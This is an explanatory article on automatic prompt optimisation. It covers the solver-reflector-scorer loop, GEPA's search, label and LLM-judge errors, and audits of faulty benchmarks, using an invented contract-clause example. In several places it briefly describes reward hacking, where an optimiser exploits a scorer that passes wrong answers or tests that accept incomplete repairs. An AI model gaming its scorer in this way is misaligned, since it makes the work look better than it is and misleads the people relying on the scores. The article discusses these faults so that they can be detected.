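# Automatic prompt optimisation by language models, and the errors hidden in prompts and examples that nobody reads

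## What prompt optimisation automates and what people stop reading

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to write and improve a language model's prompt, which is the text the model receives before or along with a task, including instructions, examples and background material. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into an instruction, which describes the task, and examples, which show how particular inputs map to outputs. These are called few-shot examples, or demonstrations. With a handful of them, a model can often do a task that it would otherwise get wrong, although its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. The context is everything the model can read when it answers, namely the prompt and any retrieved documents and saved notes.

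Two prompts with nearly the same meaning can give quite different results. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the explanation of the task, the ordering and even the formatting among the causes. The usual remedy is trial and error, which Wolfe's *Automatic Prompt Optimization* describes as a cycle in which a person changes the prompt, measures the result and keeps the better version.

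In an invented example that later sections return to, a company wants a model to sort clauses from supplier contracts by whether they comply with its purchasing rules. Its lawyers have labelled 100 clauses. An employee runs a one-line prompt, reads the clauses that the model got wrong, and notices that the model marks any clause with a cap on liability as compliant, even when the cap is far too low. The employee adds a sentence about the minimum cap and tries again. By the end of the afternoon, the prompt is better, and the employee has read many clauses, has perhaps found a wrong label or two, and knows why each sentence of the prompt is there. The reading was part of improving the prompt, but it also served as a check that nobody had planned.

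An optimiser takes over the afternoon's work, and the reading goes with it unless somebody decides to do it anyway.

### The loop of solver, reflector and scorer

Three components do what the employee did. The solver is the model that performs the task. The scorer gives each of the solver's outputs a numerical score by comparing it with the label, running a test, or using another model (an LLM judge) to assess it. The reflector is a model that reads the solver's attempts and rewrites the prompt.

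*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used optimiser built around this loop. With the contract clauses, a round would start with the optimiser drawing a small batch for the solver to sort under the current prompt. The scorer gives each answer a 1 or a 0, with a line of comment where something needs explaining. The reflector receives the prompt, the solver's written reasoning, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt. The solver then repeats the same batch under the new prompt. If the score rises, the optimiser keeps the new prompt as a candidate and scores it on a larger set of cases; otherwise it drops it. Rounds continue until the optimiser has used its budget of rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt by the solver at one case. The optimiser then returns the candidate with the best average on the larger set.

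Optimisation can change a prompt a great deal. One of Agrawal and colleagues' systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. People wrote a one-line prompt for the second search: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." During optimisation, a model added headings, a strategy for spotting missing information and a list of things to avoid. It also added an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, a detail that probably came from a single training question.

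### The objective, and three separate sets of cases

Write $p$ for a prompt, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the cases used to choose between prompts, and $y_i$ for the label of case $x_i$. Let $M(p, x_i)$ be the solver's output on that case under prompt $p$, and let $s$ be the scorer. The search looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

that is, the prompt with the highest average score over those $n$ cases. Ramnath and colleagues give essentially this objective and add that no method can solve it exactly, because the number of possible word sequences is far too large. An optimiser settles for the best of the prompts it happened to try.

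The wording of $p$ affects the score only through the solver's outputs. If a prompt with a false rule about liability caps and a prompt with the true rule lead to the same answers on these $n$ clauses, they get the same score. The formula also treats every label $y_i$ as correct, so where a lawyer has mislabelled a clause, a prompt scores higher if it leads the solver to repeat the mistake.

What the company actually wants is a different quantity, the average score over the clauses that will arrive next year. Agrawal and colleagues write their goal in this wider form, as an expectation over a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks:

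$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,s(M(p,x),\,y)\,\big].$$

No optimiser can compute that number. It has a finite set of cases, and a prompt can do well on them by luck.

This is why the three sets are kept separate. The reflector learns from the training set, and the optimiser uses the validation set to choose between candidate prompts. Neither step uses the test set, so it gives a fair estimate of how the chosen prompt will do on similar cases. DSPy, an open-source framework that includes several prompt optimisers, advises that 30 examples can already be of substantial value but recommends at least 300. It suggests using 20% for training and 80% for validation, with a separate test set. The contract company might hold back 50 clauses for the test and split the other 50 into 10 for training and 40 for validation.

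With only 40 validation clauses, luck can raise the best prompt's score considerably. If the optimiser tries twenty prompts that would each be right on 80% of all future clauses, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 91% on the validation set on average. The extra eleven points are pure chance. Real candidates tend to fail on the same clauses, so the true inflation is usually smaller. A gain like this, which does not carry over to new cases, is called overfitting. Testing the chosen prompt on the 50 held-out clauses will generally reveal it, even if nobody reads the prompt.

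They will not expose every error. If the lawyers misunderstood one of the purchasing rules when they labelled the clauses, all three sets will contain the mistake, and a prompt that has incorporated it will do well on the test too.

### Four things a person could read

The loop leaves four kinds of material that somebody could look at, and each reading can catch a different sort of error.

- The cases with their labels. A reader can find a wrong label, a clause on which two lawyers would disagree, or a lopsided sample, such as eighty clauses from one supplier's template.
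- The scorer's verdicts. Setting the solver's answers beside their marks shows whether the scorer fails a correct answer for writing "not compliant" where the label has "non-compliant", or passes an answer that is wrong. The latter fault is dangerous during a search, because the optimiser can raise the score by exploiting it, which is called reward hacking.
- The generated examples. Some optimisers fill the prompt with bootstrapped examples, cases that a model worked through itself and that stayed in because the final answer passed the scorer. With only two labels available, bad reasoning reaches the right one fairly often. A model might reject a clause for lacking a date when the real fault is its ninety-day payment term. The score cannot show this, but a lawyer who reads the rationale (the written reasoning) can see it.
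- The finished prompt. Here a reader can find an invented rule that happens to fit the cases, two instructions that conflict, or a detail from one case presented as general advice. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on prompts, lists drift from the intended meaning among the risks of automatic generation. The same review also reports a weakness of hand-written prompts, which offer no clear path to systematic improvement.

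*PrefPO* (2026) notes that two earlier optimisers, OPRO and PromptBreeder, discovered unintuitive phrases that improved performance but were hard to build on. A reviewer can see that such a phrase is odd without being able to tell from reading it whether removing it would help or hurt.

Many set-ups also give people less to read than the list suggests. DSPy's documentation says that an optimiser can start from five or ten unlabelled inputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) announces a service in which correct answers are optional and a short written description of good output can replace a metric. One of the two modes of Google Cloud's *prompt optimizer* needs only the original prompt. Users can normally inspect the finished prompt. AWS returns the old and new prompts side by side with their scores, and Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in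 Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) tells users to review the prompt before and after. Microsoft also lets users generate the test cases from records of an agent's past runs, so someone who follows the instructions may read the prompt but never read the test cases used to optimise it.

### From hand-written prompts to commercial optimisers

Few-shot prompting became common after OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and people wrote those prompts by hand. In the same year Shin and colleagues published AutoPrompt, which searched for individual tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. It chose which tokens to swap in by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each token would alter the model's error. The method needed access to the model's internals, and its prompts often made no sense as sentences. Other researchers replaced words with "soft prompts", strings of trained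 numbers that, as Wolfe notes, no person can interpret and no other model can use. As late as 2022 an optimiser called RLPrompt was producing prompts that *PrefPO* describes as ungrammatical but effective, and no one would have assumed that a colleague had checked them.

Researchers got fluent prompts by asking a language model to write them. Honovich and colleagues showed a model several inputs with their outputs and asked it to infer the instruction behind them. By Wolfe's account, the original GPT-3 did this with about 10% accuracy, while InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, reached nearly 70%. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues turned the idea into a search with APE, the Automatic Prompt Engineer, in which a model proposes many instructions and a scorer ranks them to select the best. Later optimisers added a reflector, which writes feedback on failures. Ramnath and colleagues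 count it as an advantage of such methods that people can interpret the improvements, which is true of the text but helps only if someone reads it.

Part of today's demand for prompt optimisers comes from the replacement of models, since a prompt tuned to one model may do worse on its successor. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and everyone still using it has to move to another model. AWS and Google both present their optimisers as a way to help with such moves. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes one such move. The company used a model to rate from 1 to 5 how well a document matched a search, and expected that rewriting its prompt by hand for a new model would take weeks. It used GEPA instead, and scored the results against ratings and explanations written by people who had read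 the documents.

It is hard to say how common automatic prompt optimisation is in 2026. GEPA's project page counts more than 50 production uses, at companies including Shopify and Databricks. The best independent evidence is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed builders of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) between July and October 2025. Of 53 systems in production or pilot use, 9% (about five) had prompts from an optimiser. Another 34% had prompts written by hand, and 45% had prompts that people drafted with a model's help, so model-written text also gets into prompts without any search. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed separately had explored automatic optimisation, and the teams said they preferred methods they could control and interpret. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, and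 GEPA's lead author was one of the researchers, so the survey seems unlikely to have undercounted optimisers for that period, though the products from AWS and Microsoft came later.

The same survey found that people checked outputs in 74% of the systems with reported evaluation methods, while 52% used an LLM judge, often alongside people. Checking outputs can show that an answer is wrong, but not which sentence of the prompt, or which label behind it, was responsible. Suppose the contract company's prompt has gone from 80% to 91% overnight, and nobody has read what produced the higher score. When does a higher score show that the prompt is better?

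## Checking the cases, labels and scorer before the search

A higher score shows that a prompt is better only if the labels are right and the scorer marks the answers fairly. Some faults in either hardly affect which prompt scores highest. Others make a worse prompt score highest every time, both in the search and on the held-out test. Reading the cases before the search gives the best chance of finding these faults.

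### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose that the contract company's labels take two values, compliant and non-compliant, and that each label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the clause says. Let $a$ be a prompt's true accuracy. The solver earns a point when its answer and the label are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with only two values the two mistakes must match. On average, then,

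$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

Two prompts with true accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ therefore differ in measured accuracy by $(1-2e)(a_1-a_2)$. If one label in ten is wrong, prompts that are right 90% and 80% of the time score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better prompt still scores higher, as it does on average for any $e$ below one half. At one half, every prompt scores 50%.

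But a gap of eight points is harder to distinguish from chance than a gap of ten. The number of cases needed to tell two prompts apart grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the label error rate, so 40 validation clauses with one label in ten wrong are about as informative as 26 correctly labelled ones. Adding more clauses would make up for the loss.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 labels are wrong for the same reason. The purchasing rules forbid automatic renewal, but the lawyer who labelled the ten renewal clauses missed that rule and marked them all compliant. The error rate is still 10%, but a fully correct prompt scores 90 and a prompt that omits the renewal rule can score 100. If each of the three sets gets a proportional share of the ten clauses, about four land in the validation set and five in the test set, so the worse prompt can win by about ten points in both. Adding more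 clauses labelled by the same lawyer would make this wrong result seem more reliable.

The derivation assumes that label errors are unrelated to the clause's content, so it does not cover this case. Here the content predicts the error, so a prompt can come to reproduce it. The reflector may learn the error too, since it is given marks based on those labels. A later section describes a production search in which a wrong label led to the removal of correct rules.

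### What audits of published test sets have found

Real label errors seem to be mostly systematic. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed a sample. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

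Correcting the labels of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, the ranking nearly reversed. The model that matched the original labels best fell to 29th place against the corrected ones, and the model in last place rose to first. The stronger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits. The comparison was between trained models, not prompts, but a prompt search selects on the same kind of score.

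In test sets for language models, faulty questions seem to be more common than wrong labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older test sets to make what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave every question to several leading models and read each question that at least one model got wrong. Across the fourteen text-based sets, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, and corrected the labels of only 26. One arithmetic problem mentions ten stalls and later twenty. The company's equivalent would be a clause that refers to a schedule nobody attached, so that no label is right.

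Programming tests have had the same trouble, even after expert review. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems in which a model must repair a real program, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers read each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In the largest group of faulty problems, the tests required a detail that the problem description did not state. For example, one test imports a function by a name that the description never gives, so a working repair that uses another name fails. The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, but even if the other 362 were all sound, about 16%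 of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that its faults were worse than the original's. A later commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. OpenAI has since audited the set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, counted 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers counted 249. They differed most over tests that let an incomplete repair pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-led review in 4.1%. These faults are the worst ones to miss in a prompt search because they invite reward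 hacking.

When a search learns from failures, many of those failures may come from the test rather than the model. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent errors by a leading model on six physics test sets. They traced 194 to the question or the reference answer, 95 to the scorer, and only 19 to the model. These were mostly cases that the model had failed repeatedly, so the proportions are weak evidence about the test sets as a whole, but they are a good indication of what a reflector would be reading. With two-way labels, if a solver is right 95% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, half of the answers marked as failures are correct, and that share rises as the solver improves.

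Only some of these faults change how systems rank. *BenchMarker* (2026), an automated check of twelve multiple-choice test sets, found flaws in all of them. Removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing the same number at random did, but removing questions that had leaked online or offered a shortcut to the answer left the ranking unchanged.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

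Experts' answers can be wrong too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists in each area. They first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When asked about these, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution matched the model's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An optimiser using the original answers would have counted those correct results as failures.

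A strong model's disagreement with a label is therefore a good reason to read the case again, and it is easy to obtain. The company could run two or three models on all 100 clauses and give the lawyers the disagreements first. This will not find every error because, as Vendrow and colleagues point out about their own method, it misses any bad question on which every model agrees with the recorded answer. Correcting labels only where a favoured prompt lost a point can only raise its score, so the lawyers should also read some of the cases where it scored a point.

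### How many cases to read

If a fraction $r$ of a large collection is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-r)^n$. With $r = 5\%$ and $n = 60$, that chance is 4.6%, so a careful reader who finds nothing wrong in 60 cases can put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ clean cases give an upper limit of about $3/n$, so a limit of 1% requires 300 clean cases. If three of 60 cases are faulty, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

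With only 100 clauses, somebody should read them all. Larger sets call for sampling, but a random sample can miss errors concentrated under one rule. Suppose ten of 1,000 clauses concern automatic renewal, and all ten have the same wrong label. A random sample of 60 misses all ten about 54% of the time. The overall error rate is just 1%, well within the limit that a sample with no errors supports, yet every case that tests the renewal rule is mislabelled. It makes more sense to read a few cases for each rule, supplier and labeller, and to add a random sample. A second lawyer should do at least some of the reading, because the one who missed the rule will probably miss it again.

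A random sample is worth checking even when a program picks out suspicious cases. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts review ImageNet photographs, flagged ones were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as unflagged ones. But 16% of the unflagged photographs also had a label problem, and because there were far more of them, the estimate for the whole set rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

### Comparing an LLM judge with human verdicts

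Labels are of limited use when the output is free text. Suppose the company also wants a short explanation of each decision, and an LLM judge marks each explanation as acceptable or not. To check the judge, lawyers mark a sample of explanations without seeing the judge's marks, and somebody compares the two sets.

The comparison should give two rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a prompt with true accuracy $a$ has an expected score of

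$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,a + (1 - q_0).$$

When both error rates equal $e$, this formula is the same as the one for random label errors, but the two rates usually differ. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a prompt that is right half the time scores 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Anyone who knows both rates can correct the score by solving the equation for $a$. Estimating the rates takes a fair amount of labelling. In one of Lee and colleagues' worked examples, about 200 human-marked outputs narrow the 95% interval for accuracy to a width of ten points.

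Cohen's kappa is a common single measure of agreement. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two markers would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an output:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Raw agreement can make a useless judge look good, which is why it needs correcting for chance. If the lawyers accept 85 explanations out of 100, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 85% of the time but has a kappa of zero. A judge that matches the lawyers on 80 acceptances and 10 rejections, and makes five mistakes in each direction, agrees with them 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 74.5%, so kappa is about 0.61, which counts as substantial under a widely used convention. Yet that judge still passes five of the 15 bad explanations. Kappa treats both kinds of mistake alike, but wrongly passed answers do more harm in a search, so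 specificity needs to be reported separately. Estimating specificity well takes more bad outputs than a random sample tends to supply. With only 15, the true share of bad explanations that get through could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Even a well-measured judge can rank two prompts in the wrong order if it makes more mistakes on one prompt's outputs than on the other's. Suppose the old prompt is right 80% of the time and the new one 75%, and the judge passes 95% of good answers from both. The new prompt produces more confident prose, and the judge catches only 50% of its bad answers, compared with 80% of the old prompt's. The judge would then give the old prompt a score of 80% and the new one about 84%.

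*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this sort with real models. It measured judges by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could give a confident verdict for the wrong model. Fiedler compared models, but a rewritten prompt can also change how answers read, so lawyers should mark a sample of outputs from each prompt they compare.

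A judge can give the same verdicts across repeated runs and still be inaccurate. One that accepted every explanation, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built a set of LLM judges for agents' work. The paper gives an average Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.77, but this only measures how consistent the judges were across runs. Their verdicts agreed with human ones 73% of the time on a public test set and 82% on an internal one. The judges also found 95% of the 281 errors that people had annotated in the public set, but that figure leaves out how often they reported an error where there was none.

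### Criteria that change while people grade

All of these checks assume that the lawyers know what they want before they start marking. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad while a tool proposed criteria and tried out ways of testing them. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for instance, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant thought it was hard to know how to make such decisions before seeing the outputs.

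Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out many of those criteria by grading. A fully automatic loop cannot reproduce this. The optimiser may generate thousands of outputs, including kinds nobody foresaw, and grade them all by the standard somebody wrote at the start. A model could rewrite the standard along the way, but in the study, the participants' own view of what they wanted changed, and a model cannot learn that from the outputs alone.

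The evidence is limited. The nine were experienced volunteers who had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and their criteria might have settled with more time, although Shankar and colleagues doubt it. Drift is also not always an improvement. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have understood the task better, or may just have got used to what the model can do. Still, one participant suggested a remedy that the company's lawyers could adopt with little effort, which is to make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The lawyers could then write down the standard they end up with and recheck their earlier marks against it before the search begins.

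### When a deterministic scorer is the better choice

A deterministic scorer applies fixed rules, so it always gives the same output the same mark. It suits tasks where code can define exactly what makes an answer right, such as a choice from a fixed list, a number within a tolerance, or a program that must pass certain tests. The practitioners in the study by Shankar and colleagues mostly preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases, and a model for criteria they found fuzzy. They also found the code easier to trust because they could read and change it.

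The case for fixed rules is stronger in a search because it scores so many candidates. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) argues that an LLM judge is too expensive, too variable and too hard to audit for scoring structured data in a search. Drchal's scorer matches each part of the output to the corresponding part of a reference answer and gives partial credit, so one wrong date in a long record does not reduce the score to zero. It also lists the corrections that would raise the score most, which the reflector can use. With GEPA as the optimiser, the scorer helped or made no difference on every dataset Drchal tried.

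Fixed scoring rules fail when a correct answer can take many forms. Ansari and colleagues found that the scorer caused 88 of the 130 apparent errors on two physics sets with rule-based scoring. One scorer gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. On a third set, where the scorer could also use a model, it caused three of 22 apparent errors. Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem by adding specific values to questions whose answers would have been formulas, so that the agents had to return numbers that a program could compare.

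The company can do much the same by making the solver return one of two exact strings. Otherwise, the scorer might reject correct answers because of their wording, such as "not compliant" instead of "non-compliant". If this happens to eleven answers in every hundred, an optimiser can raise the score from 80% to 91% by adding a line about wording, without making the model any better at judging contracts. Running the scorer on a few right and wrong answers, each phrased in several ways, would reveal the problem in minutes.

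## Searching for better instructions

Even with sound labels and a fair scorer, an optimiser needs a way to choose which prompts to test. It uses a language model to suggest candidates. The main search methods differ in what input they give that model and which of its suggestions they keep.

### The methods of 2022 to 2024

In its basic form, APE ranks a batch of proposed instructions once, after the model has written them all. In each round of OPRO, the model reads earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one. It may detect that prompts mentioning liability caps score higher, but it has to guess why, because the list does not show which clauses the solver got wrong.

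In ProTeGi, a model reads clauses that the solver misjudged and writes a criticism of the prompt, for example that it never gives a minimum for the cap. The model then edits the prompt to address the criticism, and several of the best versions go into the next round. ProTeGi calls the criticism a "textual gradient" because it points towards an improvement, as a numerical gradient does in ordinary training. TextGrad extends the idea to systems that call a model several times, passing criticism of the final answer back to each prompt that contributed to it. A later section discusses how far the analogy with gradients holds.

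EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder borrow from biological evolution. EvoPrompt has a model combine two prompts from a population (recombination) or alter one (mutation), then keeps the highest-scoring prompts. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions the model follows when altering prompts.

These methods became known for their scores on models that are now long out of date. The methods' ideas are still in use, and GEPA combines several of them.

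### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, applies the loop of solver, reflector and scorer to an evolving population of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues start with a pool that holds only the original prompt, score it on every validation case, and then repeat these steps:

1. Choose a parent. For each validation case, GEPA finds the highest score that any candidate has reached and notes every candidate that reached it. It discards any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. The rest form the Pareto frontier. If candidate $k$ has the top score on $f_k$ cases, GEPA picks it with probability
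$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$
2. Run a small batch under the parent and collect feedback. Besides the scores, this can include a compiler's error message or a person's explanation of the correct answer.
3. Rewrite one component. A system may contain several prompts, and GEPA takes them in turn, so the reflector replaces only one per round.
4. Test the rewrite. The new prompt must beat its parent on the same batch (the acceptance test) before GEPA validates it in full and adds it to the pool.

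An optional merge step takes two lines of descent that have improved different components and combines the better version of each.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reproduces the GEPA package's standard request to the reflector, which is to write a new instruction and to infer a detailed description of the task from the inputs. The request for a detailed description may be one reason GEPA's prompts tend to be long and full of specific details.

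The Pareto frontier keeps a prompt that has a mediocre average but solves cases no other prompt solves. Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompt to rewrite on four tasks. Always rewriting the best prompt so far raised average accuracy by 6.05 points, keeping the four best raised it by 5.11, and drawing from the frontier raised it by 12.44. Merging added about one point to the six-task average with GPT-4.1 Mini as the solver but lowered it by more than two with the smaller Qwen3 8B. The merge step has nothing to combine when there is only a single prompt, as at the contract company.

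### One round on the contract clauses

Suppose the company's search has kept three prompts after a few rounds. Prompt A, the original line, agrees with the labels on 28 of the 40 validation clauses. Prompt B adds the minimum liability cap and gets the same 28 right plus four cap clauses, for 32. Prompt C instead adds the rule on payment terms. It gets three clauses right that A and B miss, but misses one that they both get right, so it scores 30. All three prompts get the remaining five clauses wrong.

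B dominates A, so GEPA drops A. B has the top score on 37 clauses: the 32 where it succeeds and the five where every prompt scores zero. C has the top score on 35. GEPA therefore picks C with probability 35/72, or 49%, even though C's average is five points lower than B's. Suppose it picks C.

The batch contains three of the ten training clauses:

- The solver correctly rejects a ninety-day payment term.
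- It accepts a liability cap that is far too low, and loses the point.
- It rejects an automatic renewal. That is the right answer, but this is one of the clauses that the lawyer wrongly labelled compliant, so the solver loses this point too.

Prompt C scores one out of three. Nothing available to the reflector suggests that the feedback is wrong, so it writes prompt D by adding two sentences to C. One gives the minimum cap, and the other tells the solver that automatic renewal is acceptable.

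D scores three out of three and passes the acceptance test. In full validation it matches 38 of the 40 labels, raising the score from 75% to 95%. Those 38 are the 30 that C matched, plus eight more: the four cap clauses, and four renewal clauses with the same wrong label. Under the purchasing rules, however, C and D are each right on 34 clauses, because D corrects four cap clauses but gets four renewal clauses wrong that C had right.

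The round used 46 rollouts: three for the parent, three for the new prompt and 40 for validation. If D had failed the acceptance test, the round would have used six. Testing on only three clauses saves rollouts but is crude. If the parent gets all three right, no rewrite can pass. And if two prompts are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, the new one will beat the old one by luck about 31% of the time.

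### Results against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

GEPA's best-known result is a comparison with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to favour its higher-scoring attempts. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points across six tasks, and by up to 19 points, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

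The solver in that comparison was Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The 35-fold saving comes from a test of instruction following, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts, although the search continued to 3,593. GRPO did better on one task, the AIME-2025 mathematics competition, where it scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%.

The same paper reports that GEPA beats MIPROv2, an optimiser that tunes instructions and few-shot examples together and that the next section explains, by more than 10 points. GEPA led by that much only on some tasks, and its average lead across all six was about seven points with either Qwen3 8B or GPT-4.1 Mini. The widest gap was 12 points on AIME-2025, which has 30 problems, partly because MIPROv2 lowered the solver's score there from 27% to 20%. Both solvers were small models from 2025, so these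 results are weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would gain.

### Choosing the reflector, its reading and the budget

A weak reflector can still write useful prompts. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with Qwen3 8B alone, then gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by nine points. A better reflector helps more. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on seven test sets in *ESPO*, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the solver. The average was 70.9% when Sonnet was also the reflector and 63.5% when the reflector was the weaker Qwen2.5-32B. A strong reflector is also relatively cheap to use, since the round described above calls it once and the solver 46 times.

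The user can also decide which attempts the reflector reads. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine strategies for choosing them on five datasets, using one small model as both solver and reflector. Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of it came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain on the other four datasets was about 1.5 points, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by 3.1 points. Showing a balanced mix of failures and successes gave an average gain of 7.5 points, so the two strategies performed about equally well overall.

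Checking the rewrites seems to matter about as much as the information used to write them. In the same study, a reflector that saw only the current prompt and a description of the task gained 1.4 points. When Zhou and Cheng tested each of its rewrites on three cases and dropped those that did not help, the gain rose to 4.5 points, more than the 3.6 from a reflector that read an unsorted sample of attempts. Each figure comes from a single search per dataset.

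Liu, Tang and colleagues object that GEPA's reflector reads too few errors at a time. Suppose 20 training errors fall into five types, the rarest of which has two errors. A reflector that reads three random errors per round needs about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing every type, and meanwhile it writes rules for the types it has seen. Their optimiser, ESPO, gives the reflector all the errors at once and asks it to sort them into three to seven patterns before any rewriting. Adding that step alone to GEPA raised the average from 70.9% to 73.2%.

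GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. On four of their tasks, Agrawal and colleagues needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to find the best prompt. Cost is rarely an obstacle for a task of modest size. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, an ESPO run cost between $10 and $26 per test set, and Liu, Tang and colleagues estimated that a GEPA run cost about the same. But a longer search tries more prompts, which makes it more likely that the winning prompt scored highest by luck.

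Adding cases does not always help the search either. *p1* (2026) finds that optimisation works when candidate prompts differ clearly in score, and that adding varied cases can shrink the differences. If one prompt is better at algebra and another at geometry, they may score the same on a broad set of problems. The *p1* method therefore searches on a small set of cases that separate the prompts well, though these may not represent the rest. With very few cases, such as the contract company's ten, a search may not be worth running. In *MAGE* (2026), well-designed fixed prompts beat every reflective optimiser tested with only 30 training cases.

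### Two findings on faulty starting prompts

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether GEPA can recover from a bad start.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, tested GEPA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using a starting prompt that came with GEPA. The prompt asks for the final answer in a field before the working. A model writes its output in order, so it had to commit to an answer before working it out. Swapping the two fields by hand raised accuracy from 23.81% to 85.59%. GEPA left the fields in that order and added advice, including a reminder that 250 + 375 + 320 makes 945, not 940, and accuracy fell to 13.50%.

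Liu, Tang and colleagues deliberately chose bad starting prompts, using the lowest scorer from a small pool for each of their seven test sets. One told the solver to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets, and another told it to refuse to answer. The optimiser GEPA raised the average score from 31.12% to 70.91%. When it started from competent prompts, which averaged 62.60%, it reached 71.11%, only 0.20 percentage points higher.

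Both studies include GSM8K, which allows a closer comparison:

| Study | Solver | Reflector | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xia and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 23.8% | 13.5% |
| Liu, Xia and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | GPT-4o-mini | 23.8% | 23.4% |
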